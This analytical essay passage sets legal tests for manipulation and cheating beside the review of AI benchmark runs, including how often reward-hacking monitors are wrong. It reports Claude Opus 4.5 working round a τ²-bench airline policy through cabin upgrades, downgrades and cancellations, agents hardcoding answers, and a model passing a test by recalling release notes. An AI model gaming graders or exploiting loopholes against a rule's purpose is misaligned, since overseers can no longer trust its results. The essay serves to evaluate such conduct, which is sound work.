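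Goelman is right that a trader with an honest but mistaken view could escape liability, because the law required intent to create an artificial price. But a court still has to believe the trader. DRW could point to a feature of the contract that existed before it made any bids, and it had been open about its view that the price was too low. A defendant who finds a theory only after the lawsuit begins will have more trouble.

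The court also applied older law. Congress gave the CFTC broader powers in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, but they took effect too late to cover DRW's bids, as the CFTC's chairman noted in his response to the ruling. The newer power against manipulation by fraud requires only recklessness, which is easier to prove than intention (Covington, 2016).

The new power might not have covered DRW's conduct anyway. In 2015 a court considering a case against the food company Kraft held that the power covers only manipulation that involves fraud or deception. Kraft had allegedly given the market a false impression of demand by buying wheat futures without meaning to take delivery. Goelman thinks DRW's openness would probably have defeated a fraud case. Congress also banned spoofing, which is placing a bid while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept. On Sullivan's findings,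 DRW was ready to trade, so it was not spoofing either.

### A gambler who believed his method was fair

Wilson's belief in his own theory helped him, but the American gambler Phillip Ivey believed just as sincerely that his method was legitimate and lost in the UK Supreme Court. Lord Hughes (2017) gave the judgment for all five judges in *Ivey (Appellant) v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords (Respondent)*.

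In August 2012 Ivey won about £7.7 million at Crockfords, a London casino, playing a card game called Punto Banco. A croupier deals cards from a box to two positions, "player" and "banker", and customers bet beforehand on which will come closer to nine. If the first card is a 7, 8 or 9, "player" is more likely to win. Nobody is supposed to know the next card, and the casino has an advantage of just over 1%.

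Ivey used a technique called edge-sorting. The pattern on the backs of some of the casino's cards was off-centre by a fraction of a millimetre, so a sharp-eyed player could tell one long edge from the other. This is useless until someone has turned the high cards one way and the rest the other way. Ivey and another professional gambler, Cheung Yin Sun, arranged that in several steps:

1. Ivey asked whether he could keep the same cards if he won, and the casino agreed.
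2. After each hand, Sun asked the croupier to turn "good" cards one way and "not good" cards the other, as if for luck.
3. When the box was empty, Ivey said that he had won with those cards and wanted to use them again.
4. A machine shuffled the cards, which mixed them without rotating them. Ivey had asked for the machine earlier in the day.

Ivey's bets on "player" coincided with a high first card far more often once the cards were sorted. Three of the thirteen card values are high (7, 8 or 9), so by chance the first card should be high about 23% of the time. While he played with cards that had no usable flaw and while the sorting was under way, Ivey bet on "player" 35 times, and the first card was high nine times, or 26%. For the rest of that night, in the rounds with complete records, it was high in 105 of 127 such bets, or 83%. At his maximum stake of £150,000, an ordinary bet on "player"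 loses about £1,900 on average. Perfect play would have given him an edge of about 6.5%, for an average gain of about £9,750 on the same stake.

The casino returned Ivey's deposit but refused to pay his winnings, and he sued. He had some good arguments. He never touched the cards, the staff agreed to everything he asked for, and the casino had supplied the flawed cards. It also humoured superstitious customers because they generally lose. In *Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Ltd (t/a Crockfords Club)*, the trial judge, Mitting (2014), accepted that Ivey was a truthful witness who genuinely believed he had not cheated.

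One expert surveyed seven of Britain's eight biggest casino operators about edge-sorting. Four called it cheating, two called it illegitimate, and one saw nothing wrong with it. An American expert, who had once made money by such methods, said most of the people he asked did not consider it cheating. Mitting found neither survey helpful, because the first left out gamblers and the second was unsystematic. He ruled for the casino, as did two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal.

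Lord Hughes declined to define cheating, but said that it normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is "objectively improper" given the nature and rules of the game. Punto Banco is a game of pure chance, and Ivey had taken "positive steps to fix the deck". Using an unwitting croupier was no better than secretly rearranging the cards himself, and it did not matter that his method took great skill. The finding that Ivey was truthful about his opinion did not make his conduct honest.

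### Which sincere beliefs count

The two rulings only seem to disagree about sincerity, because Wilson and Ivey held different kinds of belief. Wilson's was about a fact, the value of a contract, while Ivey's was about a standard, whether his method counted as cheating. English law on dishonesty treats the two differently. Hughes discusses a visitor from a country with free public transport who gets off a London bus without paying, and who is not dishonest because he is mistaken about the facts. A thief who thinks it acceptable to steal from bookmakers is dishonest, because he knows the facts and has adopted his own standard.

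A reviewer can use this distinction outside the courtroom. If an actor says "I thought the contract was worth more", the reviewer can check the claim against the contract and records from the time. If the actor says "I thought this was allowed", that belief might be a reason to cancel a penalty, as in the South African takeover, but it cannot change the rule's purpose or make the conduct legitimate.

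### Influencing a result and falsifying it

Wilson and Ivey both changed a result on purpose and to their own advantage. Their conduct differs because of what each activity is supposed to measure or reward. A market price is supposed to measure what people will pay and accept, which includes a bid that the bidder will honour. Ivey removed the luck that Punto Banco is supposed to reward.

Participants can influence a result by contributing the kind of thing the activity is meant to count, such as a real bid in a market or a clever bluff in poker. They falsify the result if they contribute an imitation of that thing or remove a condition that gives the result its meaning.

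| | *CFTC v. Wilson* | *Ivey v Genting* |
|---|---|---|
| What the activity is for | Finding a price at which people will trade | Betting on cards nobody can predict |
| What the actor did | Made bids that others could accept | Had the croupier sort the cards |
| What the other side could see | Bids on the exchange | Cards turning, without the reason for it |
| What the actor sincerely believed | The contract was worth more than its official price | The method was not cheating |
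| Result | Manipulation not proved | Cheating |

Small changes to the facts would reverse these results. If DRW had planned to withdraw its bids as soon as anyone responded, the bids would only have imitated demand. If it had bid above its own estimate of fair value to collect more margin, the bids would have been real but the price would still have been false. If Ivey had won at blackjack by remembering which cards had been dealt, he would have used a skill the game allows. Mitting treated card counting as legitimate even though it also gives the customer an advantage.

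The CFTC could have argued that a settlement price should measure independent demand, and that bids from someone with $300 million at stake distort it. That is a reasonable rule for an exchange, but excluding DRW's bids here would have left only the private swap rate as a basis for the price, and that rate measured the value of a different product. If DRW's calculation was right, its bids made the official price more accurate.

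When the purpose of an activity is unclear, a reviewer might ask what the other side would have done if it had understood what was happening. Mitting found that the croupier would have stopped the game at once. This is useful but inconclusive evidence of deception, because casinos also turn away card counters when they spot them, and people often object to legitimate methods that cost them money. Mitting considered it immaterial that Crockfords could have protected itself with simple precautions, since casinos can take them against cheats and skilful players alike.

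A more useful test is whether the actor found the weakness or created it. DRW exploited a pricing method that the exchange had already chosen. Ivey did not cause the printing flaw in the cards, but it gave him no advantage until he had the cards sorted. The test resembles the requirement in *Emsland-Stärke* that the actor must have artificially created the conditions for obtaining an advantage. Lord Hughes said only that a player who merely notices that some cards have different backs, and bets accordingly, might not be cheating. Such a player also knows more than a game of chance is supposed to allow, but has done nothing to the cards.

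## Judging an AI solution the grader did not expect

DRW and Ivey could explain their methods to a judge. An AI system taking a test rarely gets to explain its solution, because the test's designers fix the grader in advance and the grader often gives full marks or none. If the designers overlooked a valid solution, the grader fails it. A reviewer who then finds that the system took odd steps may well suspect reward hacking.

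### The airline booking test

A well-documented example comes from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents that the company Sierra published in 2024. It includes 50 tasks set at an imaginary airline. A language model plays the customer, and the AI agent looks up and changes bookings while following a written policy. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a strict grader that compares the airline's database after the conversation with a single expected result and checks that the agent gave the customer certain information. The agent scores zero if the database differs from the expected result.

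The airline's cheapest fare is basic economy. Under the policy, agents cannot change the flights on a basic economy booking. They can change its cabin as long as the flights stay the same, and they can change the flights on bookings in higher cabins.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 combined these rules when it took an updated version of the test, τ²-bench. The *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on testing the model, describes two methods. When a customer with a basic economy booking wanted different flights, the model upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, and in some runs it downgraded the cabin again. It also cancelled bookings and made new ones for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The test's expected answer was a refusal, so the grader marked these runs as failures.

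Anthropic published two assessments of this conduct. The system card describes it as contrary to the policy's "apparent intent" and as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)", though it notes that clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the announcement discusses only a customer who pays more for a better cabin and leaves out the downgrades and cancellations.

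The model's recorded reasoning describes the upgrade as "a legitimate path within the policy", but this doesn't prove that the policy allowed it. Ivey also thought his method was legitimate. Both beliefs are about whether an action meets a standard, so a reviewer still has to read the rule to check them.

Anthropic also tested its models on a corrected version of the airline tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Rise in points |
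|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

The corrected version repaired other faults too, and the older Opus 4.1 gained almost as much, so the 17.7 points don't measure the effect of the unexpected solutions alone. The faults also distorted the comparison between models, since Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models.

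The model stopped using these routes when Anthropic reworded the policy to make its purpose clear, which was to rule out any path to a modification. That counts in the model's favour, but it doesn't show whether the original wording allowed the routes. Tax planners also drop a scheme when Parliament bans it, whether or not the earlier law allowed it.

### What the upgrade changes

Suppose Dan paid $200 for a basic economy ticket on a Monday flight but now needs to fly on Wednesday. On both days, basic economy costs $200 and economy costs $280.

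| What Dan does | Extra cost | Ticket for Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades, changes flights, keeps the upgrade | $80 | Economy |
| Upgrades, changes flights, downgrades with a refund | $0 | Basic economy |
| Upgrades, changes flights, downgrades without a refund | $80 | Basic economy |
| Cancels with a refund and books again | $0 | Basic economy |
| Cancels without a refund and books again | $200 | Basic economy |

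If Dan keeps the upgrade, he has paid the airline $80 for flexibility and is where he would have been if he had bought an economy ticket at the start and then changed it. If the airline refunds the $80 when he downgrades, he held the better ticket only long enough to change the flight, and the only lasting result is the change that the policy forbids. Emsland-Stärke's starch likewise left the Community only long enough to qualify for a refund.

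A downgrade without a refund is harder to classify. It is in effect an $80 change fee, which the airline might welcome but does not offer on this fare.

An airline could object even to the upgrade that Dan keeps. Suppose 40 of every 100 passengers would pay $80 in advance in case their plans change, and only 10 end up changing them. The airline earns $3,200 by selling flexibility in advance. If passengers know they can upgrade later, perhaps only those 10 will pay, and the airline will earn $800. It would then have a good reason to stop people from upgrading just to change flights.

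Real airlines differ on this. In the travel magazine AFAR's report *United Airlines Is Changing Its Cancellation Policy Again*, a United spokesperson says basic economy customers can pay to upgrade to standard economy and then reschedule. American Airlines' *Basic Economy* page rules out changes, with exceptions such as the first 24 hours after purchase. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi recalls human agents using these workarounds for customers and thinks the model's conduct is acceptable unless someone has told it to obey the spirit of the rules.

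This evidence favours the model when the customer keeps the upgrade, because the policy lets basic economy customers change cabin, the customer pays the full difference, and at least one large airline sells the same thing. A flag on such a run is probably a false positive, but a flag on a run that ends in a refunded downgrade is probably right. Anthropic does not report how many runs were of each kind.

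### Cancelling and booking again

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), an audit of the test, includes the airline's cancellation rules. A customer may cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the flight is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason.

If Dan booked this morning, he can cancel for a refund and buy a Wednesday ticket. He ends up with the same ticket at the same cost as after the refunded downgrade, but this is not abuse, because the policy gives every customer a day to reconsider. Yao and colleagues used this route to illustrate a good answer, in which the agent refuses to change a basic economy booking and offers to cancel it and book another flight. A reviewer therefore has to check whether a rule allows the result, not only where the customer ends up.

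Suppose instead that Dan booked a month ago and has no insurance. If the agent cancels and refunds the $200, it directly breaks a written rule. The booking tools won't stop it, because they don't check whether a customer is allowed to cancel. If the agent refunds nothing, Dan has bought a second ticket, as any member of the public could, and the airline has $400 and has to carry him only once.

Even this part of the policy is unclear, because the four conditions might limit cancellation itself or only the refund. Cao found that OpenAI's GPT-5 applied both interpretations in different runs of the same task. Anthropic does not report whether the bookings that Opus 4.5 cancelled met any of the conditions, which is what a reviewer would most need to know.

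Cao also lists a gap that none of the tasks tests. The policy does not specify whether a "business flight" must have been booked as business from the start. If an upgrade is enough and a business ticket costs $600, Dan could pay $400 to upgrade and then cancel for a $600 refund, recovering the $200 he could not have got back on his original fare. The upgrade would serve no other purpose, so this would be a much clearer case of abuse than an upgrade he keeps.

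### What the airline's rule was for

The airline is fictional, and τ-bench's designers wrote its policy as a simplified version of real ones. The answer key is the best evidence of what they wanted, but that evidence is mixed.

In one task, a customer named Ivan Rossi has a basic economy ticket on a flight with a stop and wants a nonstop flight. He is willing to upgrade if the agent tells him what kind of ticket he has. The answer key requires the agent to upgrade him and then change the flight. In another task, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund and then for a new date, and the key requires the agent to refuse. An agent that upgrades this customer and changes the flight fails, even though the key requires those same steps for Rossi.

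Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on every task, four times each. Only one of the 12 runs on Rossi's task passed. In three others, the model changed the cabin and the flight in a single operation and scored zero, even though Rossi got the same booking.

Sierra revised the tasks in 2026 as τ³-bench. Rossi now asks for the upgrade himself, and the customer with the emergency refuses any upgrade, but the policy is unchanged. Cao objects that the revised tasks imply opposite answers to the same question about the policy. Cao would add a sentence telling agents not to propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

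That sentence would make the key consistent but wouldn't explain the rule. An airline would let its agents suggest upgrades if it wanted to sell them, and would refuse even customers who ask if it wanted to prevent flight changes. Under Cao's version, only customers who already know the trick can fly on Wednesday.

Where the τ-bench answer key contradicts the policy, *PolicyBank* (2026) treats the key as the organisation's real requirements and the policy as a flawed description of them. This is useful for studying how agents learn unwritten rules, but it is an unfair way to judge misconduct, because an agent that sees only the policy cannot know what is in the key. Anthropic's view that the policy was "designed to prevent" the flight changes therefore goes further than the evidence supports.

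### How graders come to reject valid work

τ-bench's grader accepts only one result per task, so its designers tried to ensure that each task had only one correct result. They wrote instructions for each simulated customer, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, and revised the wording until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. But trial runs reveal only the routes that an agent tries. In 2024, even GPT-4o, a leading model, passed only about 35% of the airline tasks, so a stronger model could easily find a route that the designers had never seen.

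Cao found seven airline tasks in which the policy supported more than one answer. In one, a customer's flight was delayed, and the policy lets an agent give a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The correct answer in the key was a certificate without any change. GPT-5 treated a change as a required first step, so in one run it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for $150, the amount in the key. It scored zero because of the flight change. Sierra has since reversed its answer, and the agent should now give this customer no certificate.

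The three models passed 37% of their runs on the seven ambiguous tasks and 51% on the rest. GPT-5 did best on the other tasks, but its pass rate was 32 points lower on these seven, while the other two models each dropped about five points. This suggests that an ambiguous task can lower a stronger model's score more than a weaker one's. But seven tasks are a small sample, and Cao confirmed ambiguities only in tasks where at least one run had failed. Selecting tasks this way somewhat lowers their pass rate.

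Tasks can have faults other than ambiguity. Princeton HAL, a Princeton University project that ranks AI agents, has a page for the original airline tasks, titled *Benchmark*, where it warns that 24 of the 50 have known faults in grading or specification. Its page for the other 26, also titled *Benchmark*, gives the reasons for leaving tasks out. Some expected answers contain the wrong passenger details, others cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, and some tasks require action on dates that have already passed. The highest accuracy Princeton lists is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26. If the same agent achieved both, it passed only about a third of the faulty tasks.

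Graders can also pass work that should fail. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database (a separate count from Princeton's). On these tasks the grader cannot distinguish a correct run from one that takes no action, so an agent that does nothing can outscore one that finds the customer a legitimate way to travel.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reviews audits that found similar errors outside airline bookings, in tests of general knowledge, database queries and data engineering. In the database query tests, correcting the questions and reference answers could change which method ranked highest.

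### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests should be safer, since you can run the code and see whether it works. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, then runs hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI released this set of 500 problems in 2024 to improve on an earlier one. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem to remove unfair tests.

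They missed many. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the problems, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The problem counts in the table are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
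| Tests check for features missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty problems are about a sixth of the full set. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 problems, because the audit covered problems that a strong model kept getting wrong, where unfair tests are most likely.

One bug report was a request for a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The project's programmers had added a function called `get_annotation` to do this, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the report. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its work. Another report described one missing answer from a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three separate issues. Models often fixed the described issue and failed on the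 other two.

Tests like these can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Passing one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. The model did not tamper with anything, but its reasoning shows that it passed with the help of its memory of the software's release notes, which mentioned the parameter. The coding agents in *EvilGenie* similarly hardcoded answers most often where the tests accepted only one arbitrary result.

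Failing a test that requires something missing from the task description is weak evidence of poor work, and passing one may deserve more scrutiny. A reviewer can check for this by giving an engineer only the description and asking whether it contains everything the test requires. If it doesn't, the reviewer should judge the code by whether it fixes the problem described.

OpenAI had some incentive to blame the test, since the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But it was criticising its own dataset, and anyone can look up its examples.

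### A correct proof of an easier problem

A faulty specification can also make a task too easy. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Problem 124 is about numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 in a given base. In base 3 these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on, the sums of different powers of 3. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of one such number from each base. For instance, 15 = 3 + 5 + 7.

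The problem covers any set of bases, each at least 3, where subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals of the results gives at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power of each base. Erdős allowed it in two problem collections in 1997. A 1996 paper he wrote with three colleagues excluded it and, in general, other small powers too. If 1 is excluded, the bases must also have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

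In November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the 1997 version of the problem to the company's AI system, Aristotle. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out "a key hypothesis", so the problem followed from a known result, Brown's criterion.

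The argument starts by listing the powers of 3, 4 and 7 in order of size: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of different entries if the list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it. For any entry *x* after the first, the powers of 3 before it add up to at least (*x* − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (*x* − 1)/3, and the powers of 7 to at least (*x* − 1)/6. Together they add up to at least *x* − 1, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the list would start at 3 and the criterion would not apply.

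In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, which Nguyễn (2025) started, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question, but compared its difficulty to that of a competition problem. Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswritten it, though Bloom called this "pure speculation". The 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Aristotle therefore probably solved the problem as written but not the one Erdős intended.

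Even if Aristotle's proof missed the intention, it was not reward hacking, because Aristotle proved the statement it received and did nothing to make that statement easier. The airline model, by contrast, changed a customer's ticket so that a different rule would apply. Still, announcing that Aristotle had solved the 1996 problem would be wrong. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement is the one its author wanted. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician in the discussion, had asked for that check before anyone celebrated.

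Mathematicians dealt with the mismatch by recording the easier and harder versions as separate problems. *Erdős Problem 124*, in Google DeepMind's collection of formal problem statements, credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier version but still listed the harder one as a conjecture in May 2026. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes a January 2026 proof as the first that people regarded as a full and autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem, which implies that they had not counted problem 124.

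## How often a flagged case is legitimate

Individual cases show that a flag can be wrong, but not how often. That depends on how well a sign separates abusive cases from honest ones, and just as much on how common abuse was among the cases examined.

### How the base rate changes the value of a flag

The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all examined cases that are really abusive. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of abusive cases that show the sign, and the false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of honest cases that show it too. Of all the cases, a share *sp* are abusive and flagged, while a share *f*(1 − *p*) are honest and flagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really abusive:

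precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a sign appears in 90% of abusive cases and 10% of honest ones. The table applies these percentages to 10,000 cases at three base rates of abuse.

| Base rate | Abusive cases flagged | Honest cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 32% |
| 30% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 700 of 7,000 | 79% |

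The sign is equally accurate in every row. At a base rate of 1%, eleven flags in twelve are wrong, because there are 99 honest cases for every abusive one and the sign wrongly flags about ten of them.

When abuse is rare, reducing false alarms raises precision (the share of flagged cases that are abusive) more than catching the last few offenders does. At a base rate of 5%, a sign that appeared in every abusive case would raise precision only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it from 32% to 83%.

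A sign with low precision can still be useful. A flag that raises the chance of abuse from 5% to 32% is a good reason to ask the taxpayer some questions, but weak grounds for a penalty.

The base rate is hard to know, partly because it depends on which cases one counts. Abuse may be rare among all companies that lease equipment but common among those that bought a scheme from a particular promoter. An authority that investigates only flagged cases also can't measure the detection rate, because it never learns how much abuse it missed.

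If someone has measured *s* and *f* on a sample, they can estimate the base rate *p* from the share of cases flagged. That share is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In the middle row of the table, the sign flags 14% of cases, and the formula gives (14 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 5%. Anyone who took 14% as the rate of abuse would think abuse nearly three times as common as it is.

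### When a second sign adds information

Reviewers rarely rely on one sign. In the 5% row, 450 of the 1,400 flagged cases are abusive. If a second sign is just as strong, and having one sign doesn't make the other more likely within either the honest or the abusive group, both signs appear in 405 abusive cases and 95 honest ones. Precision then rises to 81%, but a reviewer who requires both signs misses 95 of the 500 abusive cases instead of 50.

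If the second sign always appears with the first, all 1,400 cases have both and precision stays at 32%. Real signs are usually only partly correlated. If half of the honest cases with one sign also have the other, 475 honest cases and 405 abusive ones have both, and precision is only 46%.

Circular payments, pre-arranged steps and companies without staff often occur together in honest business, because circular payments have to be planned and a company that only holds one asset needs no employees. Lenders like such companies because they have no other business that could run up debts.

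Suppose a bank finances a ship. A new company borrows the price, buys the ship and leases it to a shipping line, which deposits cash with the bank as security for the rent. Everyone signs on the same day. The deal now involves a company with no staff, a set of pre-arranged steps and money returning to the lender, all because the bank wanted security. Since these warning signs have the same cause, an officer who finds all three has learned little more than one who finds only one.

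Some official definitions of one warning sign include another. The EU's reporting rules describe circular transactions partly by their use of "interposed entities without other primary commercial function", so someone who counts the circular transaction and the empty company as separate signs may be counting one feature twice.

Evidence is stronger when it has a different cause from the evidence already found. A bank's wish for security explains a deposit, but it doesn't explain a price far above market value, such as the one in *Tower MCashback*, or a letter to shareholders that gives the tax saving as the reason for a structure, as in the South African takeover.

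### What the German notifications show

EU countries have collected reports of certain cross-border arrangements since 2020 under a directive known as DAC6. An arrangement must be reported to the tax authorities if it has a hallmark, which is a feature listed in the directive. Advisers and banks usually have to make the report, but sometimes the taxpayer does.

The Austrian tax adviser Bendlinger (2023), in *DAC 6*, summarises the German government's answers to its parliament. By 31 March 2023 the federal tax office had received 26,921 notifications, about three quarters of them from advisers and other intermediaries. Officials grouped similar notifications into models instead of judging each one separately.

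| Result of the review | Models | Notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative action needed | 24 | 4,268 |
| No legislative action needed | 140 | Not given |
| No result given | 42 | Not given |
| All models reviewed | 206 | Not given |

The 24 models are 12% of those reviewed, and their 4,268 notifications are 16% of all those received. Neither percentage measures the precision of the hallmarks.

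An adviser who reports an arrangement is saying that it has a listed feature, not that it is abusive. Advisers also have reason to report when in doubt. In Austria, which applies the same directive, failing to report can bring a fine of up to €50,000. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation* uses the phrase "defensive reporting" for notifications of standard commercial transactions.

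The German officials were asking whether the law should change, so "no action needed" does not mean that an arrangement was legitimate, either. If an arrangement is abusive but the existing GAAR already defeats it, the law may not need to change. New legislation can also be needed precisely because the present law allows an arrangement. Bendlinger reports hearing from the finance ministry that the 24 models were within the law and that officials already knew of them. On that account, even these 4,268 notifications might include no abuse in the legal sense.

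The government did not answer when asked how many notifications had led to an audit or a criminal investigation, which would have been more useful to know. It had spent €44.5 million on the system, not counting staff, and had no figure for the extra tax collected.

The notifications are also not a fair sample of all cross-border planning. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the European Court of Auditors raised concerns in November 2024 about the low quantity and quality of the reports and tax authorities' limited use of them. People with the most to hide may be the least likely to report, which would mean that reported arrangements are more often legitimate than unreported ones.

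### The proposal to drop the generic hallmarks

In June 2026 the Commission proposed to remove the hallmarks it found least useful. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) would delete the whole generic category, which covers three features:

- a promise to keep the arrangement confidential;
- an adviser's fee that depends on the tax saved;
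- standard documents that many clients can use with little change.

EU countries had filed 79,274 reports since 2020, and the Commission attributes 35% of reporting to these features, the generic hallmarks. Honest arrangements can have them too. A bank that lends to a thousand companies uses the same contract each time, and a business may want confidentiality to keep its plans from competitors. The generic hallmarks already applied only when a tax advantage was one of the main benefits someone could expect from the arrangement, but this condition evidently did not exclude enough ordinary deals.

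The European Commission (2026) expects the deletion to cut reporting by 35% and save businesses €40 million a year. The reduction in reporting may be smaller, because a single report can cite several hallmarks. For example, an arrangement with standard documents and circular payments would still have to be reported because of the payments.

The proposal would also exempt about 3,000 multinational groups that are subject to the 15% global minimum tax. A group that must pay at least 15% on its profits in each country has less to gain from moving them, so the base rate of abuse should be lower among these groups. The same hallmark is therefore weaker evidence of abuse in their files than elsewhere.

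The proposal would keep the hallmark for circular payments and another that, according to the law firm Matheson's *Recasting DAC*, makes most group reorganisations reportable. Matheson probably means the hallmark for moving functions, risks or assets between related companies in different countries when the move is expected to cut the transferring company's earnings by more than half over the next three years. This hallmark has no tax-benefit test. A group that moves its only French factory from one subsidiary to another abroad will usually have to report the move, even if its tax bill goes up. The Council must adopt the proposal before it becomes law.

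### Cash deposits just under the limit

The German government did not publish what an inquiry into each notification would have found. American auditors, however, reviewed the files of cases flagged by a different sign, a run of cash deposits just below $10,000. US banks must report cash transactions above that amount, and such a run is the usual sign of structuring, the offence of splitting up deposits to avoid a report. The government may seize money deposited this way.

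The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the independent watchdog of the IRS, published the audit *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* in 2017. The auditors took a random sample of 301 structuring cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015 in which the IRS had seized property.

| What the auditors found | Cases | Share of the 278 |
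|---|---|---|
| Money from an illegal source, or other illegal activity | 26 | 9% |
| No evidence of either | 252 | 91% |
| Source of the money unknown | 23 | Not counted |

ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the auditors found no tax violation either in 231 of the 252 cases (83% of the 278). The government kept $17.1 million from those 231 cases.

The deposits therefore had a precision of about 9% as evidence of crime other than structuring. If all 23 unknown cases involved criminal money, the precision would be 16%. A sign with the 90% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate assumed earlier would have a precision of 9% if about one case in ninety were criminal.

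Structuring is illegal even with lawfully earned money, so these figures do not show that 91% of the owners had broken no law. The government has to show that the owner split the deposits, knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it. The audit does not establish how many of the 252 cases met all three conditions. It does note that the reports exist to help the authorities find crime, and that the IRS's seizure programme had the same aim. Measured against that aim, most of the seizures were false positives.

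Ordinary cash takings can produce this pattern. Of the 252 cases, 210 mainly affected businesses that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. A restaurant that takes $9,000 a night and banks it every morning will make a long run of deposits under $10,000, even if its owner never thinks about the limit.

Investigators could have asked about this first, but in most cases they interviewed the owners only after taking the money. In 54 cases the owners gave a realistic explanation or defence. In 43 of those cases, TIGTA found no evidence that the investigators had considered it.

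The law already required a second check, since a warrant to seize property needs probable cause. But the investigators based probable cause mainly on the same pattern of deposits. The warrant requirement therefore added little independent evidence and could not remove many false alarms.

In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in 2014, and it fell to 22 in 2015.

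### How often AI monitors are wrong

AI evaluators can measure errors better than tax authorities can, because they can read every line of a program and run it again. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues checked the flagged runs by hand. The counts in the table come from the paper's May 2026 revision. The hidden-tests row excludes the nine problems with faulty tests.

| Method of detection | Runs | Flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags wrong |
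|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 308 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Hidden tests | 435 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Check for changed test files | 462 | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The GPT-5 judge flagged only about 1% of the runs that were not reward hacks, but 3 of its 12 flags were still wrong because fewer than 4% of the runs were reward hacks. The table's caption gives 12 reward hacks, but the correct number is probably 11. The judge caught 9 and missed 2, and the figures for the other six judges and the study's separate results for the two agents involved also imply 11.

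Two of the judge's three errors were on problems whose tests were faulty. The programs calculated the correct answer and then hardcoded the number of decimal places the tests expected. The third error was on the legitimate program with an adjustable parameter.

Hidden tests also wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest runs. Four of their nine flags were wrong, three on programs that were too slow and one on a program that missed an edge case. Three other flags were for shortcuts that handled many inputs without solving the problem in general, and two were for hardcoded answers. If shortcuts don't count as reward hacking, seven of the nine flags were wrong. The hidden tests also missed three of the five reward hacks on these problems.

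Adding the nine faulty problems raises the number of hidden-test flags to 14, but the number of wrong flags stays at four, so their share drops from 44% to 29%. The share drops because agents hardcoded answers more often on the faulty problems, not because the tests got better at separating honest runs from dishonest ones.

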